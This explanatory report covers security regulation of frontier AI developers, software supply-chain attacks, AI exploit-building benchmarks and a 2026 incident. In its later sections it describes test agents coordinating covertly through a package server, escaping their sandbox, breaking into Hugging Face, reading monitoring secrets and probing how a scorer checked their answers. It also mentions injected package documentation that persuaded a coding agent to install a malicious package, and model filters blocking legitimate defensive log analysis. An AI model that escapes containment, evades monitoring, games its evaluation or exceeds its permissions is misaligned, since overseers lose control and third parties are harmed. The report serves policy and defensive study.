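# Security regulation and audit of AI developers and their software supply chains

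## What is being secured, and what rules can do

Security regulation of AI developers consists of the laws, technical standards and outside examinations that govern how companies protect the AI models they train and the software they use to train them. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by the amount of computation used to train their models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

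Many of the methods for regulating AI developers' security are older than AI. Regulators developed them for nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals and defence contractors. Like any other software company, an AI developer runs code written by outsiders every day. It differs in that its most valuable asset is a file of model weights, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can use.

### What there is to steal

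A model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Somebody who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or terms of use, and the developer cannot recover the copy. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for weights, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct lines of attack.

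Weights are easier to guard than know-how because a company can keep them on a few servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques that make training cheaper or models better are spread across code on laptops, documents, chat threads and researchers' heads. They can leak through a conversation over dinner. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a thief who gets only the methods may still save years of work.

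The remaining assets are credentials, customer data and internal test environments. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to a system. They include signing certificates, which a company uses to mark an app as its own so that the operating system will run it. Customer data means the conversations, documents and code that users hand over. Internal test environments are closed-off machines where developers measure what a new model can do, sometimes with its usual restrictions removed. OpenAI (2026) described one in which models could use the network only to install software packages. In a breach that became public in July 2026, models under test got out of that environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

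### How a stranger's code reaches a training cluster

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small package that reads configuration files. Only a few ordinary steps separate that person's laptop from a cluster of AI chips.

1. The volunteer uploads a new version to a package registry, a store from which programmers download software components. PyPI is the main one for the Python language, npm for JavaScript.
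2. The developer's internal mirror fetches it. A mirror is a server inside the company that downloads a package on the first request, keeps a copy, and supplies that copy to every machine that needs it later.
3. A build system assembles the training program. An engineer may have named a dozen dependencies, meaning outside software that the program needs in order to run. Each of those has dependencies of its own, and the volunteer's package may come in three or four levels down, where nobody at the company chose it.
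4. The build system packs everything into one bundle, and each machine in the cluster gets a copy. The package now runs with the permissions of the training program, which has to read and write weights.

It may be that nobody at the company has read any of this code. The mirror gives the company one place to block a bad package or hold back new versions for a few days. But the mirror is often outside software too, as it was in OpenAI's test environment. Two other tools are meant to make this route visible: the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and provenance, which is a verifiable record of where and how they were built.

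An attack in the spring of 2026 followed the early part of the route. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that a hacking group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in the publishing process of TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries, to distribute 84 malicious packages. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' devices and stole credentials from some of the internal code repositories those employees could access. Those repositories also held the signing certificates for the company's apps. OpenAI had already begun rolling out a setting that makes the package installer reject versions younger than a chosen age, but the two devices did not have it yet. The company found no evidence that the attackers reached customer data, production systems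 or its intellectual property. This is OpenAI's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm for the investigation.

The incident also affected OpenAI's users, because an AI developer supplies software as well as using software from others. Someone with the certificates might have passed off a fake app as genuine, so OpenAI replaced the certificates, and everyone using its Mac apps had to update them by 12 June 2026.

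Other companies build products on an AI developer's models and let its coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision) work inside the automated pipelines that test and release their software. These uses are a larger part of what has to be secured than desktop apps. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the share of enterprise coding done with Anthropic's agent Claude Code at 54%, a figure best taken as a rough sign of scale. An attacker who tampered with such a widely used agent could reach many companies' code at once.

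### "Protect the weights", in six forms

The simplest rule for a frontier developer is "protect the weights", but what it requires in practice depends on the instrument that contains it.

California law makes security rules binding indirectly. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased model weights without authorisation. The law does not specify how strong those practices must be.

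A standard can fill that gap by spelling out what counts as adequate. A prescriptive standard might require the company to encrypt the weights and get two people's approval for every copy, while an outcome-based one might require it to ensure that an organised criminal group could not take them, but let it choose how. A standard is binding only once a law, a contract or the company's own promise adopts it, and developers have not settled on one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of standards in their published frameworks.

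An attestation is a signed claim. In security rules, the word commonly means a statement by the company itself, although the international vocabulary for this kind of assessment, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, also includes statements by outsiders. For example, the head of security might sign a letter saying that the company encrypts the weights and that two people approve each copy. The letter does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

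*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards. To check how well the model weights are protected, an auditor might read the access logs, interview the people who approve copies, and try to make a copy without approval.

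An audit can lead to a certification, a formal statement that a company or product meets a named standard. *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, a former international accreditation body, gives the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. Anthropic says it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such certificates cover management, meaning who is responsible, which policies exist and how often someone reviews them, so a company could hold one and still have its model weights stolen.

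California's statute sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report an incident that the law covers, or departs from its own framework. Theft of a model's weights is not in itself a violation, so a developer that followed a weak framework and met the law's disclosure and reporting requirements would owe nothing under this statute if its weights were stolen.

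### What a working regime needs

Mitch and colleagues studied how American security regimes in other industries combine such instruments. They found the same four elements in every regime, and compliance tended to be patchy where one of the elements was weak. The failures in the right-hand column come from their case studies.

| Element | What it consists of | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
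| Institutional capacity | A body with the legal authority, expertise and staff to run the regime | The office that enforces US health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose |
| Requirements | A clear statement of what companies must protect, and how well | The Department of Homeland Security did not review its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade |
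| Verification | Audits, inspections, automated scans, incident reports, attestations | Some scanning tools for payment-card security missed known flaws, and firms with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, bad publicity | Some electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's standards while these were voluntary; a 2005 law added penalties |

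California's rule on model weights has a requirement, an enforcer and a fine, but it is weak on verification because nobody has to audit how a developer guards the weights. The developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, must report certain incidents and may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

The four elements are a checklist for getting companies to comply, and compliance is only a proxy for security. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't tell which kind of regime protects best, because too little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. They also outline four governance models for AI, ranging from self-regulation to government-enforced standards.

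### Would companies do it anyway?

The usual case for regulation starts from who bears the loss. A firm that considers only its own finances spends on protection as long as the next dollar saves it at least a dollar in expected losses. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a weights theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cost the developer $300 million, the measure saves it an average of $6 million a year, so the developer sensibly declines. If the theft would also do $1 billion of damage to other people, the average saving to everyone, including the developer, is $26 million a year, and the measure is worth buying. Economists call the loss to others an externality. Mitch and colleagues find this reasoning behind the rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a failure can hurt the public more than the owner. They add that security is costly and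 slows development, so a developer that expects its rivals to skimp has a reason to skimp too.

One objection is that the developer's own stake is bigger than the example allows. Its weights and methods are expensive to produce, business customers may leave a supplier that loses their data, and several leading developers published security frameworks before California required them. If a theft would cost the developer $600 million, the same measure saves it $12 million, and it has reason to adopt the measure without regulation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 named safety incidents and reputational harm among the risks to its business. Companies have to list their risks in such filings, so this is evidence that Anthropic sees the danger but little evidence of how much it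 spends on security. The objection probably holds for much ordinary security, such as keeping customers' data private. It holds less well where customers cannot tell good security from bad, and Brundage and colleagues observe that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The sponsor of California's law also had the competitive problem in mind, as a California Senate press release describes the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". Reputation is weakest as a safeguard against a state that secretly copies the weights, because the developer loses no customers over a theft that never becomes public.

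## Why a model's capability does not settle how secure anything is

Regulators can't react to a theft that never becomes public, so lawmakers look for a warning sign they can measure in advance. For AI they usually pick capability, meaning what a model can do when someone sets it to a task, or use training computation as a rough stand-in for it. Capability appeals to them because a developer can test whether a model is able to break into software before releasing it. That test measures what the model can do, but not whether anyone will break into a particular system, how much they will take, or how long they will stay.

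The argument that capability does not determine outcomes goes like this:

1. Whether an attack succeeds, and how much harm it does, depends on the attacker's skill (some of which a model may supply) and also on the target: whether it has a flaw within reach, which safeguards stand in the way, how soon a fix arrives and how quickly somebody notices the intruder.
2. Targets that face the same models differ a great deal in these respects.
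3. The differences are large enough to turn a successful attack into a failed one.
4. So nobody can predict the outcome from the model's capability alone.

Few people dispute that the target matters. There is a good deal of evidence from 2026 on how much targets differ and whether those differences determine whether attacks succeed.

The premises support the conclusion that a model's capability is not enough to predict outcomes. Capability still matters, because a better model breaks into more systems when everything else stays the same. Whether it matters less than safeguards is a separate question that requires measuring both effects, and the answer could differ from one safeguard to another.

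### A backlog in numbers

Suppose researchers using an AI model report 300 flaws a month in the software that a group of hospitals runs, and its maintainers can fix 120. The backlog grows by 180 a month and reaches 2,160 after a year. If the researchers get a better model and report 600 a month, the backlog grows by 480 a month instead. The extra reports don't make the software worse, because the flaws were already there, but they don't make the hospitals safer until someone writes more fixes.

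Now suppose the maintainers can fix all 300 flaws as they arrive. A patch protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. If installation takes 60 days, each month's flaws stay open for 300 × 60 = 18,000 flaw-days, where one flaw-day is one known flaw left open for one day. Cutting installation to 30 days halves this exposure to 9,000 flaw-days, with no change in the model or the flaws.

Installing patches faster helps much less while fixes are scarce. With 120 fixes a month, it saves 3,600 flaw-days each month, but a backlog of 2,160 unfixed flaws adds about 64,800. A rule setting deadlines for installing patches would do little for these hospitals until the maintainers had more help.

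Flaw-days measure attackers' opportunity, but harm also depends on how often they take it. Suppose each open flaw has a 1 in 9,000 chance per day of leading to a breach. The hospitals then suffer about two breaches a month if they install patches slowly and one if they install them quickly. If attackers' better models triple that chance, the hospitals suffer three a month even with fast installation, which is more than they had with slow installation before. The example therefore supports the claim that capability alone does not determine security, but it does not show whether capability or patching matters more.

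### Found and fixed: Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Six weeks in, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer on how fast anyone could find them.

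Outsiders can follow only the open-source half of the project. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the figures for 22 May: 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates there were roughly 650 new reports a month and 100 patches, a worse ratio than in the hospital example.

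In May, Anthropic could fairly say that many of its reports were recent, since maintainers by convention get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

The number of open reports can overstate how many vulnerabilities still need fixing, though. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers also leave some real bugs alone because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. The number of patched flaws, in turn, can overstate how well users are protected, because "patched" means that the maintainer has released a fix, which users may not have installed. Claude models had also produced far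 more candidate flaws than these reports cover. By November there were 37,966, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of fixes, 217, which Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated in the trade press. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, took the number from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The ledger looks incomplete, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws) to Anthropic. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that it is partly right and partly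 based on a misreading of the figures. The 629 figure is the better count of patches, though it is still small.

Some of VulnCheck's other findings are harder to dismiss. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had also patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. A raw count of AI-discovered flaws therefore overstates how much danger has been found, and overstates even more how much has been removed.

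Patching went faster where the code's owner had staff to do it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. It attributed the speed largely to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough, since the flaws patched with Opus 4.7 may have been easier and the figures come from the company selling the tool. Still, the weaker model was associated with more patches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability determines the result.

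Glasswing's partners mostly fix flaws out of public view, so the project may have done much better or worse at fixing than the open-source numbers suggest. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) relays Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, but that figure doesn't show how many were fixed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly for patching, which is the bottleneck.

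### How much of this was the model?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said it is untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details that would let others check.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that the debate had conflated, finding a flaw and building an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

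Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview reported five issues in it, only one of which was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. So Schneier is probably too dismissive about building attacks but may well be right about finding flaws. The gap between one flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox also shows that the number of flaws a model finds depends heavily on the code and on who has searched it before.

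Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Claude found. VulnCheck knew of real attacks that exploited 2 of the 442, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. The figure doesn't show which, and it leaves out any flaws attackers have found with their own models.

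### The same flaws with the defences on and off

Glasswing changed the model, the budget and the targets at once. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each task gives an AI agent the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to build an attack that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. To prove the attack worked, it must retrieve a secret string that it could not read without those privileges. A second AI agent then checks that the attack used the given flaw. Academics designed the benchmark, although staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors.

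For the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences such as address randomisation, which stops an attacker from predicting where a program's contents are in memory. They also removed the filters that developers put around their models. They then repeated the successful tasks with the standard defences on.

| Model | Tasks solved, defences off | Of those, solved with defences on |
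|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The middle column shows that capability matters, since Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 on identical targets. Comparing the results across each row suggests that capability is not enough, because ordinary defences, some decades old, stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and every attack by the four weakest models.

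The table gives weaker support to the claim that safeguards matter more than capability. Mythos Preview solved 45 tasks with the defences on, three times as many as Opus 4.6 solved with them off. These defences would not have kept risk at its old level when the newer model arrived.

Filters around the model had a much bigger effect. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, its successes fell from 120 to none. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 simulated attack tasks. The model was the same each time, but the number of tasks blocked depended on what the user was approved to do. According to The Hacker News, an ordinary user had every task blocked at the first prompt, and a security team approved for defensive work had 46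 blocked. A team approved to attack systems with permission had none blocked, and the model completed 34.

Wang and colleagues used their default prompts, so the zero result does not show how well the filters would work against someone trying hard to get around them. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without the filters, so the model's capability comes much closer to determining what they can do.

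ExploitGym's scores are best read as evidence about one stage of an attack, because the benchmark also leaves out most of what determines whether a real attack succeeds. The agent is given the flaw, nobody monitors the network, and nobody installs a patch partway through. Some tasks may be impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws permit a full attack with the defences off.

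### The case for looking at the supply chain

*Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Mario Vuksan's 2026 commentary for the news site CyberScoop, argues that nearly all of the year's incidents with AI agents ran through the software supply chain, and that this had little to do with how capable the models were. His examples include the July escape from OpenAI's test environment through a flaw in its package mirror, and a Claude model that published malicious packages on PyPI during an Anthropic test. Attackers whom his researchers tie to a North Korean group also wrote a package's documentation to persuade AI coding assistants, and an agent based on Claude Opus added the package to a cryptocurrency trading project.

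Vuksan concludes from these cases that training affects what an agent attempts, while "Infrastructure decides what it can actually do." A permission system can establish that an agent may install a package, but somebody still has to inspect the package's contents, and he wants this done before the agent touches the file. His firm, ReversingLabs, sells such inspections and is a partner in Nvidia's agent-security platform, which his article discusses.

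His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and an incident that involved no AI model supports his view. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package in May 2026, 77 minutes after it was published. The project had set a seven-day waiting period for new packages, but its package installer was too old to support the setting and skipped the check. The package stole credentials that contributed to a malicious release of an Nx product a week later. A newer installer would probably have prevented the theft, whatever tools the attackers had.

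But Vuksan's list shows the routes that attacks took, and we can infer little from a route about how much skill it required. To leave a test environment through a zero-day, a model has to be able to find and use one, and a weaker model might have stayed inside. The cryptocurrency case supports his argument better, since the attackers needed only an agent that would believe what it read. He also picks his incidents from those that became public, and doesn't count the attacks that good inspection stopped or that took another path. His evidence makes it sensible to spend money on securing the supply chain, but doesn't establish that capability has a small effect.

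### When a better model beats an old safeguard

The best reply to the whole argument accepts that outcomes depend on safeguards and adds that safeguards depend on capability. A lock is adequate against the burglars who existed when someone fitted it. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Mythos Preview as the first model to break consistently through the sandboxes of modern browsers and operating systems. (A sandbox confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the machine.)

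Anthropic has reasons to promote Mythos Preview, but ExploitGym partly supports its claims about the model. GPT-5.4 solved 15 of the V8 tasks with the defences off and none with V8's sandbox and address randomisation on. Mythos Preview solved 38 with the defences off and 17 with the same defences on. Across the whole benchmark, the share of successful attacks that still worked with the defences on was higher for stronger models, rising from none for Opus 4.6 to 6% for GPT-5.4, 18% for GPT-5.5 and 29% for Mythos Preview.

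Patching one flaw may also protect less than it used to. In 69 further tasks, Mythos Preview obtained the secret string through a different flaw from the one it was given, often a more useful one nearby, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Much of the benchmark's software is old and has many flaws, so this would happen less often with current versions, but it weakens the hospital example's assumption that each fix removes one opportunity.

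There is less evidence about whole networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn wrote in a news report on the same tests that they could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The reply is therefore strong for single technical barriers but unproven for an organisation with several layers of defence and staff monitoring alarms.

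If the reply is right, capability thresholds are still useful. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which extra duties begin, and crossing one is a good reason to retest safeguards before a breach occurs. A threshold can also determine how heavily a developer must guard its weights. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper, urges governments to treat the rise in AI cyber capability as a national security risk in itself. Epoch AI concluded that if models with such capability became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

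They may not have long to prepare. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of CyScenarioBench in June, and the stronger Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. By October, Opus 5.5 had completed 34 of 50 tasks (68%) without the filters. The upward trend is clear enough, though the settings may have differed between these runs.

A threshold requires measuring capability, however, which is harder than a single score suggests. Epoch AI found that people disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger one. Results also depend on how long the test runs. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A regulator who tested the wrong version or ended the test too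 early could misjudge whether a model crosses the threshold.

### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides expect more breaches if a model like Mythos Preview becomes available without filters, for example because someone steals or publishes its weights, but they disagree about who would suffer them. Suppose that in the year before, serious breaches hit 2 in every 1,000 organisations that ran standard defences and installed patches within a week, and 10 in every 1,000 that took months. If those figures then rose to 3 and 30, the standard defences would have held, and most of the new harm would have come from neglect. If they rose to 15 and 30, attackers using the model would be getting past defences that used to be good enough, and telling other organisations to copy the careful ones would no longer be an adequate policy.

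Such a comparison would need care, because organisations that patch quickly also tend to have more money and may attract more determined attackers. Following the same organisations before and after helps with that. The comparison would also need records that link each breach to the defences in place at the time and the dates patches were installed, along with records of defences and patch dates for organisations that were not breached.

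A laboratory can run a smaller version now by testing each new model on the full ExploitGym set, against both the old defences and updated ones. If the share of attacks that survive keeps climbing from Mythos Preview's 29% even as engineers improve the defences, capability is improving faster than the defences are. If each round of improvements pushes that share back towards zero, regulators should watch how quickly people build and install those improvements.

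## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the safeguards that failed

Running a test like ExploitGym is itself a security risk, because the tester switches off the filters on a model that may be good at attacking software. OpenAI was running ExploitGym in July 2026 when the models under test escaped through flaws in the internal package mirror and broke into Hugging Face. The mirror was a copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog.

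Most of the published detail comes from a 37-page technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike helped the company check its main findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to study only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings missed in May and June relies largely on OpenAI's own reporting.

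### From a note on a server to a public disclosure

The attackers were AI agents, each a copy of a model working on a separate task. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board.
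- **26 May:** Agents used the server to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A day after agents gained administrator rights over the server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The agents' traffic had crashed the server the night before. Staff looking into the crash discovered the break-in and took the server offline.
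- **6 July:** OpenAI reported the flaw behind the break-in to JFrog and began using a rebuilt server.
- **7 July:** Cyber tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and staff began stopping the tests.
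- **20–21 July:** OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production workers, the machines that process datasets for the live site. They took full control of at least one production machine, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, which many other AI developers download. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

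On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face had little that the agents needed. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that ExploitGym asks for, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program would check whether they had obtained the strings legitimately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised a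 score. A company that plans its defences around who would gain from an attack would not have expected this one.

Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### Four failures and what would have addressed them

The table lists four failures on OpenAI's side. The last column gives a judgement, based on the timeline, of whether a requirement would probably have changed the result in each case.

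| Failure | Kind of requirement that addresses it | Would it probably have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials: many workloads used the same login for the package server | A separate login for each workload, with only the rights it needs | Not by itself. OpenAI withdrew the shared login on 5–6 July, and agents were online again by 8 July |
| A trusted supplier component: test machines had no internet access, but the package server did | No outside connection for any service that a high-risk test can reach; staff load approved packages beforehand | Yes, for the route the agents took. A rule on prompt patching would not have, because JFrog published its fixes on 27 July |
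| An alert not escalated: the test went on after 27 June | A written rule that a suspected escape stops the test, and that it restarts only once someone has found and closed the route | Yes, if the rule covers restarting as well as stopping |
| Slow attribution: OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Logs that tie outgoing traffic to a particular test, and staff who check them against reported breaches | Too late for Hugging Face, but it would probably have protected the 956 secrets |

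If OpenAI had separated the shared credentials in April, the research model that led the July attack might not have picked up the habit of unauthorised communication. Agents built the first message board with the shared login, and the model trained during the weeks when that board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. Even with separate logins, though, agents could have found another place to leave notes.

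JFrog draws a different lesson about its own product in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). The company calls the speed of repair the leading factor in security and says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Other customers who run their own copies got fixes on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report, which is quick by the usual 90-day convention. But agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server about 47 hours after it came online, using flaws that nobody had yet reported. No supplier could have patched those flaws in time, so the protection had to come from how OpenAI connected the server to everything else.

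The number of flaws in the server supports the same conclusion. JFrog's public list of security advisories has 20 entries from December 2021 to January 2026 and 43 from 27 July to 28 August 2026. Most of the new flaws had probably been in the product for some time before anyone looked this hard. Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), a Canadian government notice, records that by 11 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added three of them to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A company that relies on such a server to contain a dangerous test risks a model finding the next flaw before anyone else does.

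The alert of 27 June, two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's production machines, was the best chance to prevent the breach. Responders worked out that day that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way through the network, but they had no rule that made this a reason to stop. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

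The events of early July are good evidence, though, that stopping alone would not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the tests on 5 July and, within about a day, removed the shared login, blocked the weak points it knew of, told JFrog and rebuilt the server. It then restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents were communicating, although one team had seen signs of it in May and responders had described it in June. A stopping rule needs a condition for restarting, and somebody has to collect what different teams have noticed before deciding that the condition is met.

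Under a stricter rule that OpenAI has since written, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had applied this rule to the alert of 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors existed in July but did not run on these tests. OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the investigation, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack. Still, OpenAI could have run monitors on these tests, because a monitor, unlike a filter, can run without affecting the score.

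Attribution was slow partly because each company had only part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. A legal duty to report incidents would have helped little that week, because OpenAI did not know it had an incident to report.

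Hugging Face had weaknesses too. Agents found 14 working user credentials in a dataset on its public site, and flaws in its dataset processing let them run code. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models. The models' filters blocked this defensive work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

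### Anthropic's open connection

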